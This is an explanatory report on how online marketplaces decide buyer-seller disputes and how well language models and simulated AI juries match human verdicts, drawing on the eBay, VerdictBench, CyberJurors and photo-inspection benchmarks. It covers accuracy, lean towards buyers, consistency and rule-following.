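# Can large language models reliably adjudicate consumer disputes?

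## How are disputes between online buyers and sellers decided, and what is a reliable verdict?

A consumer dispute in online commerce is a disagreement between a buyer and a seller over a purchase, such as when a parcel never arrives or contains the wrong phone. Very few reach a court. The marketplace or payment company that handled the sale usually decides who keeps the money, under its own rules. This is adjudication, in which a third party gives a verdict for one side, whereas a mediator only helps the two sides reach a deal themselves. Until recently, the adjudicators were mostly employees following a rulebook, with some simple software for the easy cases. Large language models are programs that produce text in response to text and, in many cases, images. They can now do a version of the same job, using the claims, photographs and rulebook to produce a verdict with reasons.

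The volume of disputes explains the interest in using language models to decide them. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2016 article's figure of over 60 million disputes a year on eBay. Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes over card payments in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019.

### From complaint to verdict

Most complaints fall into a few types. The two most common on eBay, according to Tsurel and colleagues, are that an item never arrived and that it differed significantly from its listing. Damage usually counts as the second type. PayPal's *Buyer dispute resolution* also lists payments that the account holder never authorised.

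The type of complaint determines what the adjudicator has to check. For a missing parcel, the adjudicator looks at tracking data. For an item that doesn't match its listing, someone has to compare the two, and for an unauthorised payment, the condition of the goods doesn't matter. A buyer who has changed their mind often has no claim if the seller doesn't accept returns. So the label on a complaint can decide the outcome before anyone weighs the evidence. Morton (2026), in *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse*, describes a buyer who ordered a men's jacket and received a women's one. The buyer chose "not as described", but none of the follow-up reasons offered by eBay's new AI assistant fitted, so the buyer picked the nearest one, which was about size. The seller refused the return, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour. Morton's evidence is a handful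 of posts and screenshots from eBay's user forum, which is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

The buyer normally has to contact the seller first. eBay gives the seller three business days to respond, after which the buyer can ask eBay to step in. eBay usually answers within 48 hours, and a buyer who disagrees can appeal within 30 days by providing new information.

Software handles the easiest cases. Under a typical rule described by Tsurel and colleagues, the buyer wins if tracking shows no arrival and the seller doesn't respond. In one of their examples, a seller asked for another week because the parcel was late. Tracking showed no movement and the buyer had not confirmed receipt, so the software automatically decided the case for the buyer. Some platforms send nearly every case through software first. In *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*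 (2026), platform workers describe a fixed order in which the system proposes a settlement and a worker sees the case only if the customer rejects it.

Staff decide the remaining disputes. An eBay arbitrator follows a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. The arbitrator can see the delivery records, the price, the messages between the two sides and the history of both accounts, and gets through only a handful of cases an hour. Two cases in the eBay study show what the tree alone can miss. In one, a buyer who paid $142.99 for a BlackBerry phone said the box arrived empty and provided photographs of it. The seller had over twelve years on the site and more than 2,000 past disputes, so the seller's record didn't obviously help. The arbitrator ruled against the buyer after finding eight open cases from the same account, all about empty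 boxes and similar items. In the other, a buyer complained that a "large" bag was small, but the seller won because the listing gave exact measurements.

A few marketplaces hand disputes to a crowd jury, a panel of ordinary users. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one on a second-hand platform. The platform randomly assigns 17 anonymous jurors, who each vote and give reasons separately, and the side with more votes gets the money. Filling a panel with volunteers typically takes several days.

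A marketplace has a stake in the disputes it decides, because buyers who lose may stop buying. Among eBay buyers who lost a dispute, 12 percent bought nothing in the next seven weeks, compared with 9 percent of those who won. Buyers can also turn to outside bodies, which don't simply rehear the marketplace's case. For example, a buyer can ask their bank to reverse a card payment, a procedure called a chargeback. Under eBay's *Payment Dispute Seller Protections*, eBay then closes any open case of its own on the same sale, and the bank's decision stands.

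eBay, a bank and the Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that settles complaints against financial firms, each ruled on a dispute over a phone sold in 2022. The ombudsman's 2024 decision, *DRN-5008833*, gives the facts. The buyer first told eBay that the order was an accident and that the phone came in the wrong box. eBay treated this as a change of mind and let the seller refuse the request, which its system then closed. The buyer then told the bank that the phone was not as described. The seller sent a photograph of the phone taken before posting, but the bank found for the buyer. The ombudsman never learned why. eBay's payments company took the money back from the seller, who was left without the phone or the payment. The ombudsman ordered the company to repay the seller with 8 percent interest, because its terms had not made this risk clear to a private individual.

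That route is narrow, because the Financial Ombudsman Service has power over eBay's regulated payments company but not over its marketplace. In the service's 2026 decision *DRN-6195491*, another seller had lost both the item and the money, this time because of a verdict by the eBay marketplace itself. The ombudsman accepted that the loss was real but could not do anything about it.

### Why the truth often stays unknown

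In the 2022 phone sale, three decision-makers each reached a different answer, and it's still not clear whether the phone matched its listing. The buyer kept the phone throughout the dispute, and the ombudsman mentions no inspection. The ombudsman expressly set aside whether the buyer was telling the truth and ruled on whether the payment terms were fair.

The seller knows what went into the box and the buyer knows what came out, but the adjudicator usually saw neither event. A photograph of an empty box is equally consistent with a courier stealing the phone and a buyer hiding it. Tracking can show that a parcel reached a door, but not what was in it. Nobody is going to send an investigator when the phone costs $142.99 and adjudicators decide a few cases an hour.

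When the evidence doesn't settle a dispute, adjudicators rely on the burden of proof, which determines which party loses. The seller tends to bear the burden when a parcel is missing, and can meet it with tracking that shows delivery. The buyer often bears it in disputes over condition. In the rules that Sun and colleagues gave their models, a buyer can return goods for serious defects or a serious mismatch only with "conclusive evidence".

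Suppose a buyer says a second-hand laptop arrived with a cracked hinge, and the seller says it was fine when it was shipped. Each provides a photograph, but neither photograph has a reliable date. Whoever has the burden of proof loses. That verdict is correct under the rules, but it may well be wrong about what happened to the hinge.

### The first attempt to predict eBay's verdicts

Before language models were good enough to try on this task, Tsurel and colleagues trained classifiers on eBay disputes. A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort new ones into categories, in this case "buyer wins" and "seller wins". Their data came from 72,023 disputes on eBay's American site between 2010 and 2019. Each dispute had 937 features, covering the type of claim, the price, details of both accounts, and a computer-generated summary of the messages.

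The best classifier, a large collection of decision trees that correct one another's errors, matched the arbitrator's ruling in 86 percent of cases. Sellers won 59.6 percent of cases, so a program that always picked the seller would have matched about 60 percent. When given only the messages, the classifier matched 67 percent. That low figure is weak evidence about how well text can predict rulings, because the software that processed the messages was far cruder than a current language model.

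The 86 percent looks better than it is for two reasons. eBay had over 40 possible outcomes, including partial refunds and settlements, and the researchers kept only disputes in which an arbitrator had actively ruled for one side. The classifier also did worse on harder disputes. It was right in 96 percent of cases without an appeal, 88 percent with one and 80 percent with two. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of at least 92 percent, which doesn't fit the 86 percent elsewhere in the paper, so the downward trend is safer to rely on than the exact percentages. In many appealed cases, a second member of staff had reversed the original ruling, sometimes after seeing new information.

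The classifier's most useful feature was which party had first escalated the dispute. Using that alone, it could rank a random case won by the seller above a random case won by the buyer 79 percent of the time. The seller's country and the date on which the seller last changed their account details also helped. It's hard to imagine a rule under which that date would decide a dispute. The classifier had learned what tends to go with winning, and could predict verdicts without assessing the facts in dispute, such as whether the bag was large.

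### What a language model receives and returns

A language model can start judging disputes without any past cases, using only a prompt, which is the text (and sometimes pictures) it is given. The simplest prompt in *CyberJurors* casts the model as a professional juror on a second-hand platform, gives it the case details, and asks for a reason and a conclusion, which must be either "Buyer" or "Seller". A fuller prompt adds judgment rules, the platform's written guidance on which side should win in different situations. For example, ordinary wear doesn't entitle the buyer of used goods to a refund, and a description in the chat history counts for more than the display photographs. This prompt also tells the model to check whether either side has made up its evidence.

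The case details can include the listing, the messages, each side's claims and the images or video frames. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, can examine the crack in the hinge directly, while a text-only model depends on what the parties wrote about it. Neither can open the parcel or phone the courier, and neither can look up the buyer's other eight cases unless somebody connects it to those records or puts them in the prompt. The reason a model gives for its verdict is also generated text, so it may be a good argument for the verdict without describing how the model reached it.

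Much of the AI now sold for handling disputes leaves the verdict to someone else. Visa's new tools draft a merchant's reply to a dispute, estimate the merchant's chance of winning and summarise documents for the bank's analyst. Entering the verdict is a small step by comparison. In PayPal's documentation for software developers, a command called "adjudicate" requires only one value, for the buyer or for the seller. The command works only in a test environment, where it simulates a decision that PayPal's staff normally make.

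A poor verdict affects who gets the money, whereas a poor draft only takes someone time to fix. In practice the difference can be small. Tsurel and colleagues noted from earlier research that people who receive a specific recommendation tend to follow it over their own judgment, and an adviser whom nobody overrules is in effect deciding the dispute.

A model can also decline to decide for either the buyer or the seller, which is called abstention. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) presents a system for sellers' appeals against a marketplace's restrictions, in which "request more information" is a third possible answer.

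### Four things that "reliable" can mean

The usual test of a model is agreement with a reference verdict, the decision that a human adjudicator gave in the same case. This test is easy to run because platforms have millions of old decisions, but those decisions may be wrong. eBay assigned one arbitrator to each case, and a team leader justified this to Tsurel and colleagues by saying that agreement between arbitrators "would be high", which was an expectation, not a measurement. The human may also have had information that the model lacks. In the appeals that Du and colleagues studied, senior reviewers often overturned a decision because they had made an extra check, such as consulting a supplier database, and not because they had reasoned better about the same documents. A model given only the original file can't reliably infer the result of such a check.

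Agreement with human decisions doesn't show that a model applies the rules correctly. The eBay classifier agreed with staff in 86 percent of cases without applying any rules. A model that does apply the rules correctly can also be marked wrong, for example if the arbitrator overlooked the measurements in a listing and refunded the buyer. To test whether a model applies the rules correctly, an expert has to work out the right verdict from the rules, which takes time.

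A reliable verdict is also consistent, meaning that the same case gets the same answer. A flip is a change of verdict when the case hasn't changed, caused by a new run, different wording, reordered evidence or an updated model. An overall score can hide many flips. If a model got 80 of 100 disputes right on Monday and 80 of the same 100 right on Tuesday, but made entirely different mistakes each day, 40 of Monday's 100 winners would lose on Tuesday. Consistency isn't enough on its own, though, since a program that always answers "seller" is perfectly consistent.

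None of these measures tests whether a model can be deceived. Suppose a buyer edits a crack into a photograph of an undamaged screen. A model that matches staff on every honest case, follows the rules exactly and always gives the same verdict on the same case could still accept the crack as real, apply the rule on serious defects and order a refund every time. Agreement scores can even reward this error. If the human adjudicator was fooled by the same photograph, the reference verdict favours the forger, and a model that spots the edit is marked down. Testing resistance to deception therefore requires cases in which the tester knows which evidence is false, usually because the tester made it.

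### The measures, with small examples

Suppose staff have decided 100 disputes, 70 for the seller and 30 for the buyer. The base rate of seller wins, meaning their share of all cases, is 70 percent. A program that always answers "seller" agrees with staff on all 70 seller wins and none of the 30 buyer wins. A model agrees with staff on 42 of the seller wins and 27 of the buyer wins.

| | Always "seller" | Model |
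|---|---|---|
| Seller wins matched, of 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Buyer wins matched, of 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 69% |
| Average recall | 50% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.40 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference. The program that reads nothing scores higher on it than the model does. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. On a batch in which each side should win half the cases, the same model would score 75 percent and the program 50 percent.

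Recall is the share of one side's reference wins that the decider also gives to that side. The model's recall is 60 percent for sellers (42 of 70) and 90 percent for buyers (27 of 30), so its average recall is 75 percent. The average gives both sides equal weight, however many cases each has won, and a decider that always picks the same side gets 50 percent. But the average doesn't show which side is losing out. This model finds for the buyer in 55 cases, while staff did so in 30. It has a lean, meaning that it systematically favours one side more often than the reference verdicts do, and only the separate recall figures show this.

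Cohen's kappa measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce. Staff find for the seller 70 percent of the time and the model 45 percent. If the two had nothing to do with each other they would still both say "seller" in 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5 percent of cases and both say "buyer" in 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5 percent, which makes 48 percent agreement by luck. The actual figure is 69 percent. Kappa is the gain over luck divided by the largest gain possible:

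(0.69 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can also measure how much two human adjudicators agree to begin with.

Fabricated evidence needs two separate measures. The detection rate is the share of fabricated items that a system flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items that it flags by mistake. Suppose buyers submit 1,000 photographs, 20 of them fake, and a detector has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It catches 18 of the fakes but also flags 49 of the 980 real photographs, so nearly three out of four accusations are against honest buyers. If 200 of the 1,000 were fake, the same detector would catch 180 and wrongly flag 40, so a little over four in five accusations would be right.

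## How often do models agree with human jurors on real marketplace disputes?

The most direct public test of language models on disputes between real buyers and sellers is VerdictBench, which Sun and colleagues built and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It contains 6,000 cases that 17-person crowd juries had already decided on a second-hand marketplace. On the cases kept for testing, the best single model agreed with the jury 63.5 percent of the time. Always picking the seller would have matched the jury 62.7 percent of the time. The researchers' own system, CyberJurors, in which a model plays all 17 jurors, agreed with the jury 72.9 percent of the time.

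The first two numbers are almost the same, but the models weren't all guessing. Some could tell strong claims from weak ones fairly well, and made most of their errors by siding with buyers far too often.

### The cases

The marketplace lets jurors see the whole file of a case they voted on, along with the final vote. Sun and colleagues recruited 14 volunteers with a higher education and, with their permission, collected 8,471 records of disputes they had judged, between May and December 2025. The researchers then removed duplicates, files with missing fields or unreadable images that they couldn't recover, and cases they couldn't strip of personal details, which left 6,000. Disputes with broken or missing files are probably messier than most, so the final set may be slightly tidier than the marketplace's real caseload.

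An average case has 14 images and 0.9 videos, though only about a third of cases have any video. Buyers submit 5.5 pieces of evidence on average and sellers 2.5. The extra evidence doesn't seem to help buyers, because the researchers found no visible link between how much each side submitted and who won. The outcome depended on whether the evidence addressed the point in dispute. In one case about a vacuum cleaner, the seller had a video of it charging normally before the sale. The buyer filmed it on arrival with the battery at 2 percent and a warning light flashing, and the jury found for the buyer.

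Sellers won 62.6 percent of all cases. Their win rate ranged from 55.9 percent for electronics and appliances to 75.9 percent for virtual goods and services, which platforms often treat as non-returnable. Juries were unanimous in 13.9 percent of cases and split 9 to 8 in 9.1 percent.

The researchers used half of the cases to build their system, a sixth to tune it and a third to test it. Sellers won 1,258 of the 2,005 test cases, or 62.7 percent.

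### Fourteen models and one very simple program

Six of the 14 single models received only the text written by the two sides. The other eight were multimodal and also received the images and up to 30 frames from each video. All 14 got the simplest prompt, without the marketplace's judgment rules.

Only two models beat the program that always picks the seller. Gemini 3 Pro, which received images, matched the jury in 63.5 percent of cases, and GPT-5.2-Chat, which didn't, matched it in 63.4 percent. Gemini 3 Pro beat the program by 16 cases out of 2,005, which could easily be luck. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.1 percent, Grok-4 54.4 percent and GPT-5.2 48.3 percent. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision scored lowest at 40.9 percent, far enough below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip to suggest a fault in how the test was run.

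The eBay classifier's 86 percent can't be compared fairly with the results on VerdictBench, because the classifier had trained on past rulings from the same site and could use the history of both accounts, while the models on VerdictBench had neither.

### The lean towards buyers

Sun and colleagues report average recall as well as accuracy. Together, the two figures are enough to work out which side a model's errors fall on, which accuracy alone can't show.

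Take GPT-5.2-Chat. Call the share of buyer wins that it matched *b* and the share of seller wins *s*. Its average recall was 0.6875, so

b + s = 2 × 0.6875 = 1.375

Its accuracy was 0.6344, which is 1,272 matches out of 2,005. The test set has 747 buyer wins and 1,258 seller wins, so

747b + 1,258s = 1,272

Replacing b with 1.375 − s gives

1,027 + 511s = 1,272

s = 245 / 511 = 0.48

b = 1.375 − 0.48 = 0.90

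GPT-5.2-Chat agreed with the jury in about 90 percent of the cases buyers won but only about 48 percent of those sellers won. These figures imply that its precision, the share of its verdicts for one side that agree with the jury, is 51 percent for buyers and 89 percent for sellers. The average of the two, about 70 percent, matches the average precision the paper reports separately, which supports the calculation.

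The same calculation works for the other systems. ChatEval and AgentCourt are earlier, text-only systems in which several simulated people debate a case.

| | Images | Accuracy | Buyer wins matched | Seller wins matched | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "seller" | no | 62.7% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | no | 63.4% | 90% | 48% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 60.8% | 86% | 46% | 0.28 |
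| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 63.5% | 81% | 53% | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 59.1% | 80% | 46% | 0.24 |
| Grok-4 | yes | 54.4% | 56% | 53% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | yes | 52.9% | 82% | 36% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 48.3% | 54% | 45% | −0.01 |
| ChatEval | no | 65.9% | 70% | 63% | 0.32 |
| AgentCourt | no | 66.7% | 52% | 76% | 0.28 |
| CyberJurors | yes | 72.9% | 58% | 81% | 0.41 |

GPT-5.2-Chat found for the buyer in 66 percent of cases, while juries did so in 37 percent. It still agreed with juries 63 percent of the time, compared with about 46 percent expected by chance, so its decisions partly reflected who deserved to win. Grok-4 had almost no lean, but it could hardly distinguish the cases juries decided for buyers from those they decided for sellers.

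Suppose a model gives each case a hidden score for the strength of the buyer's claim, and finds for the buyer whenever the score passes a threshold. On this picture, GPT-5.2-Chat's threshold is too low for this marketplace, since it matches jurors on 90 percent of buyer wins but only 48 percent of seller wins. If the scores for buyer wins and seller wins form two bell curves of equal width, these rates put the centres of the curves about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The best threshold would then give an accuracy of roughly 74 percent, slightly higher than CyberJurors. This estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curves, and nobody has tried adjusting the threshold. A developer could easily do so by asking the model to rate the buyer's claim from 0 to 100 instead of naming a winner, and then choosing the cut-off using old cases.

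At the most accurate threshold, the model would match jurors in about 85 percent of the cases sellers won but only 57 percent of the cases buyers won. Choosing a threshold for overall accuracy tends to shift errors onto the side that wins less often, so a marketplace might reasonably prefer one that spreads errors more evenly.

The lean toward buyers is easiest to see in the closest cases. When 17 jurors split 9 to 8, the evidence must be nearly balanced, so an impartial model should do about equally well on narrow buyer wins and narrow seller wins. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 66.5 percentage points higher on the buyer wins, which means it found for the buyer in about 83 percent of these cases, averaged over the two groups.

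No experiment has established why models lean toward buyers. Sun and colleagues call this a "pro-consumer" bias and say it is strongest when the point in dispute is unclear. One obvious possible cause is that the models weren't given the marketplace's rules. Someone who knows only how ordinary shops work would probably give a refund for a scuffed bag, but on a second-hand site the buyer may have agreed to the scuffs. Adding the rules did raise accuracy, by 4.6 points in the researchers' own system. Models may also be swayed by the amount of evidence rather than its strength, since buyers submit more than twice as much as sellers. Rerunning the test with the same number of items from each side would show whether that matters.

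Jury bias could also explain part of the lean. Jurors on these platforms are buyers and sellers, and may side with whichever group they belong to. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, studied this in-group bias using data from Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace. If a jury pool favours sellers, an impartial model will appear to favour buyers. This seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as DeepSeek-V3's, but VerdictBench has no independent expert verdicts that could settle the question.

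### How good are the human jurors?

The 14 volunteers also provide a human benchmark. Over all 8,471 records, their votes agreed with the final verdict 80.3 percent of the time.

This is slightly flattering, because each volunteer's own vote helped to decide the verdict. It can only have made the difference in a 9–8 case. With any wider margin, the other 16 votes produce the same winner on their own. In a 9–8 case, nine of the 17 jurors are on the winning side, and if any one of them had stayed away the rest would have tied 8–8. These cases make up 9.1 percent of the total, so if the volunteers were typical jurors, the share of matches that depended on their own vote was

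0.091 × 9/17 = 4.8 percent

Counting those ties as matches inflates the volunteers' figure slightly. If a coin toss had settled the ties, half would still have counted as matches, and the figure would fall by 2.4 points, to about 78 percent. Counting every tie as a miss would lower it to 75.5 percent.

A typical volunteer was about 14 points better than the best single model at predicting the jury, and about 5 points better than CyberJurors. The comparison isn't exact, because the human figure includes records that were later dropped. The volunteers also had the advantage of knowing the marketplace, while the single models worked without its rules.

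About one in five human votes went against the final verdict, and in a 9–8 case, one changed vote would have reversed the outcome. A different panel of 17 jurors would surely have decided some of these disputes the other way. Even an excellent adjudicator could not match every verdict in VerdictBench, so 100 percent agreement is the wrong target for a model.

### Why didn't the pictures help?

The eight multimodal models averaged 53.0 percent and the six text-only models 55.8 percent. This is strange, since the multimodal models received the same material plus the photographs.

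The averages are weak evidence that images lower scores, because the two groups contain different models. Without Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, the multimodal average rises to 54.7 percent, and the best model in each group scored almost the same. A proper test would run one model on the same cases with and without the images. The closest comparison here is between GPT-5.2-Chat, which scored 63.4 percent from text, and GPT-5.2, which scored 48.3 percent with images. The two models are related but not identical, so the 15-point difference can't be attributed entirely to the images.

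One reason the pictures didn't produce a clear gain is that the parties describe their own evidence. A buyer who uploads a video of a dead vacuum cleaner will also write that it won't charge, so a text-only model already has the claim and lacks only the proof. If most claims are honest, the proof may not change many verdicts.

Sun and colleagues blame the length of the files. They think a model that receives a dozen or more images at once doesn't examine any of them closely enough to find the detail that matters. A multimodal model had to process about 8,000 to 49,000 tokens (fragments of words and images) per case, compared with fewer than 1,600 for a text-only model. Sampling the videos could also lose details. With a limit of 30 frames, a model receives one frame for every four seconds of a two-minute video, so it can miss a brief flash of a warning light.

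Work on other tasks supports the idea that models find it hard to combine several images. *OMIBench* (2026) tests models on olympiad-level problems spread over more than one image. Worked examples with several images helped more than examples with one, but examples without images helped the most.

A rival explanation is that models see the images well enough but reason less about them. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared models' answers to text with their answers to pictures of text. The drop in performance on pictures was associated mainly with shorter reasoning, and much less with misreading the text. Training the models to write out long reasoning again recovered much of the loss. A page of text is very different from a photograph of a dented kettle, so this finding may not apply to dispute photos. But VerdictBench capped every model's output at 2,048 tokens, which may have left some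 models little room to reason about 14 pictures.

If perception is the problem, the model needs to look at fewer images more closely, but if reasoning is the problem, it needs to write more before it decides. CyberJurors makes the model do both, so we can't tell from its success which change was needed.

### How CyberJurors examines a case

CyberJurors runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that on its own agreed with the human jury only 52.9 percent of the time. Each simulated juror works through a case in four stages.

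1. The model reads the text and writes down what each side wants and what the dispute is about.
2. It picks one piece of evidence to inspect, going by the text that came with it. It looks at the images or video frames, notes any details that help the side that submitted them, and judges whether it has seen enough. If it hasn't, it picks another piece, up to a limit of three rounds. It does this separately for the buyer and the seller.
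3. It compares the two sets of findings, looking for contradictions and listing the strengths and weaknesses of each side.
4. It applies the judgment rules and gives a verdict with reasons.

In the vacuum cleaner case, the model would identify charging as the issue, look for the buyer's video of the battery, and compare it with the seller's earlier video, roughly as a careful person would. One weak point is that the model chooses evidence in the second stage by the accompanying text, so a party can influence what it looks at by writing a good caption. Since buyers submit 5.5 pieces of evidence on average, a three-round limit will also often leave some unopened.

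The 17 jurors have different invented personalities and backgrounds, and each follows some of the others, as on a social network. After every round of voting, each juror sees the reasons given by those they follow and a summary of the whole discussion. Voting stops after three rounds, or earlier if more than 80 percent agree.

The jurors also get precedents. A language model first turned the real jurors' reasons in each training case into a few general rules. CyberJurors then finds the most similar training case and gives each juror up to three of that case's rules. This is a large advantage over the single models in the table, which had no guidance from this marketplace.

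To measure what each part contributes, the researchers added the parts one at a time and ran each version on the 986 tuning cases:

| Version | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54.2% | |
| + judgment rules | 58.8% | 4.6 |
| + four stages, evidence chosen once | 64.1% | 5.3 |
| + repeated choosing and inspecting | 67.3% | 3.3 |
| + jury of 17 | 70.2% | 2.8 |
| + precedents | 72.5% | 2.3 |

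Always picking the seller would score 62.8 percent on these cases, and the model needed both the rules and the four stages to beat that. The gain from each part depends on the order in which the parts were added, so precedents might have added far more than 2.3 points to a model that didn't already have the rules.

A single simulated juror provides most of the benefit. The full system scored 5.2 points higher than one juror but used about 17 times as many tokens. On 100 sample cases, the full system used about 620,000 tokens per dispute, while GPT-5.2-Chat used about 1,600.

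The additional components in CyberJurors can help, as in a dispute over whether a seller had failed to mention signs of wear on a hat. GPT missed the relevant pictures and concluded that the seller hadn't disclosed the wear. Gemini detected the yellowing but fabricated a claim that the hat was "97% new". AgentCourt identified what both sides wanted but still sided with the buyer. CyberJurors found the relevant pictures and reached the same verdict as the real jury. But the researchers chose this example to illustrate their own system, so it doesn't show how often CyberJurors succeeds where the others fail.

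Much of CyberJurors' improvement over the same small model working alone comes from better judgment. Average recall rose from 59 to 70 percent, and on the bell-curve assumption the distance between buyer wins and seller wins roughly doubled. CyberJurors is also 9.5 points more accurate than GPT-5.2-Chat, but most of that lead comes from a threshold that suits a marketplace where sellers usually win. Its average recall is only 1.2 points higher, at 70.0 against 68.8 percent, and on the bell-curve assumption it separates the cases no better than GPT-5.2-Chat does from text alone.

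The jury and precedents that Sun and colleagues present as a cure for bias certainly removed the lean towards buyers, but they seem to have introduced one towards sellers. CyberJurors matched 81 percent of seller wins and 58 percent of buyer wins. In disputes that the real jurors had decided 11 to 6 for the buyer, the simulated jurors were right only 37 percent of the time before any discussion and 46 percent after it, both below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

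The simulated jury also predicts poorly how divided a real jury would be. Its vote count was off by an average of 4.7 votes out of 17 because the simulated jurors tend to agree with one another, unsurprisingly, since the same model plays all of them.

Nobody has published a version of CyberJurors that runs on a stronger model. Rules, stages and precedents took Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 53 to 73 percent. With the same guidance, Gemini 3 Pro might go well past 73 percent, or it might gain much less because it already separates the cases fairly well.

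Results from a related task suggest that giving a model the right information helps a great deal. The system that Du and colleagues built for sellers' appeals against a marketplace's restrictions matched expert reviewers in 95.8 percent of cases, compared with 70.8 percent for a plain language model. In live use, the figure was 96.3 percent. The largest single gain, to 87.5 percent, came from making the model name the checks behind each conclusion and letting it ask for more information when a check was missing. The rest of the improvement came from past cases in which a senior reviewer had corrected a junior one.

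These numbers can't be compared with VerdictBench's. The appeals are between a seller and the platform, so no buyer gives a competing account. The system also started from a junior reviewer's written analysis and could decline to decide, whereas models on VerdictBench had to pick a winner every time.

### Can models judge the condition of goods from photographs?

VerdictBench tests every part of judging a dispute together, so a wrong verdict could come from misreading a photograph or misapplying a rule. Two other tests from 2026 separately measure how well models inspect photographs. Both use genuine pictures from online commerce, so they don't measure whether models can spot fakes.

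Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OxyEcomBench*, tested 20 models on 29 tasks from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 69.1 out of 100. The leading models did well on a task that required them to detect damage in 177 single photographs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.3, GPT-5.2 scored 96.0 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.5, while some small models scored around 50.

But most disputes require more than spotting a crack in one clear picture. A "not as described" complaint requires comparing the goods with the listing, and models did badly on a similar task. When given several images and asked whether the seller's material was consistent with the product, they averaged 20.8 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored 12.0. They often missed a slightly different colour or a missing accessory and answered that everything matched. The benchmark deliberately includes difficult near-matches,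 so these scores probably exaggerate how often models would fail on ordinary cases. Even so, a tendency to overlook subtle differences would favour sellers in these disputes.

That is the opposite of the lean towards buyers on VerdictBench, but both results can be true. A text-only model on VerdictBench sees no pictures, so its lean can't come from them. A multimodal model could miss a small mismatch in the photographs and still accept a buyer's written complaint about it. Neither benchmark tests that combination.

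*PhoneQC* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder inspection task. People trading in a used phone online upload up to six photographs of the outside and a screenshot with details such as storage and battery health. Before the phone arrives, staff use these to fill in a form on its identity, condition and defects. The researchers asked models to fill in the same form for 335 orders, mostly for iPhones, and scored the answers from 0 to 100.

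The five commercial models scored between 30 and 32 on the orders they answered, which made up 59 to 82 percent of the total. They passed the rest to a human or gave no answer. A fixed form with the most common answer in every field scored 28 without using any photographs. On the items about appearance, every model got only about a quarter of the available points.

Damaged phones were harder than clean ones. One of the commercial models, Step-1o, averaged 38 on phones in mint condition and 23 on those with an inner crack, counting only the orders it answered. Giving the models a separate program's guesses about where the damage was lowered the form score for five of the six models that could be compared.

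The set-up explains some of this. Each model received at most three photographs, shrunk to 448 pixels on the longer side, which may have made hairline scratches invisible. The rule for choosing photographs covers the front, the back and a side or the bottom, so the models may never have received the screenshot with the battery figure. The test also left out the leading American models. PhoneQC is therefore poor evidence of the best that models can do with full-size pictures, but better evidence of what happens when a company shrinks the pictures to save money.

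The contrast between 98 and a quarter of the points makes sense given what each task requires. Detecting damage in one picture is close to a yes-or-no question. Filling in a condition form means finding every defect, placing it on the right part of the phone and judging how bad it is. Disputes over second-hand goods usually require the second skill, because a serious defect entitles the buyer to a refund but ordinary wear doesn't.

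### What about newer models?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all replaced the models that did best on VerdictBench, and no results for their successors have appeared. The 63.5 percent figure is for models from around the end of 2025, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the limit of what models can do now. New results will need some care too, because the cases are on a public website and the verdicts may be in a newer model's training data.

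Better models should read photographs more accurately and keep track of long files more easily. It's less clear that they will favor one side less, because the right threshold for a ruling depends on the particular marketplace's customs, which even a better model has to learn.

The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from *EviBench* (2026), a November test of product questions in which some of the evidence is missing or contradictory. GPT-5.5 picked the right answer 86.8 percent of the time but correctly identified the state of the evidence only 38.5 percent of the time. An adjudicator needs to do both, because the state of the evidence determines when to fall back on the burden of proof.

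## Do models follow the written rules they are given?

The best models follow a clear rule very reliably when nobody disputes the facts. In one experiment, GPT-5 applied the right law in all 200 runs, while federal judges given the same case did so about half the time. Marketplace rulebooks, however, tend to be long and vague. Models do much worse when they have to pick the relevant rules out of a long rulebook, and different models decide the same case differently when a rule is vague.

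### What following a rule involves

Suppose someone pays $180 for a used phone on a marketplace that uses the judgment rules Sun and colleagues gave their models. The listing says "almost new" and its photographs show a clean phone. Before the sale, the seller wrote in the chat that the back had light scratches and battery health was 88 percent. When the phone arrives, the back is scratched and battery health is 79 percent. It also works only with one network's SIM cards, which nobody had mentioned. The buyer wants a refund.

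The adjudicator has to find the rules that apply to each complaint and then read their conditions. For the scratches, these are the rules on ordinary wear and on which description counts. The marketplace allows a refund for a serious mismatch only if the evidence is conclusive, so a buyer who meets only one of these conditions still loses.

Deciding whether the facts meet a rule's conditions is often the hardest part. The rules don't define "serious" or "conclusive", so they don't settle whether a nine-point gap in battery health is a serious mismatch, or whether a screenshot is conclusive if the buyer could have taken it on another phone.

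Ordinary wear doesn't justify a refund unless it is obvious and the seller failed to mention it. This seller mentioned the scratches, so the exception doesn't apply. The photographs in the listing show a clean back, which conflicts with the chat. The rules rank the chat above the photographs, so the buyer loses on the scratches.

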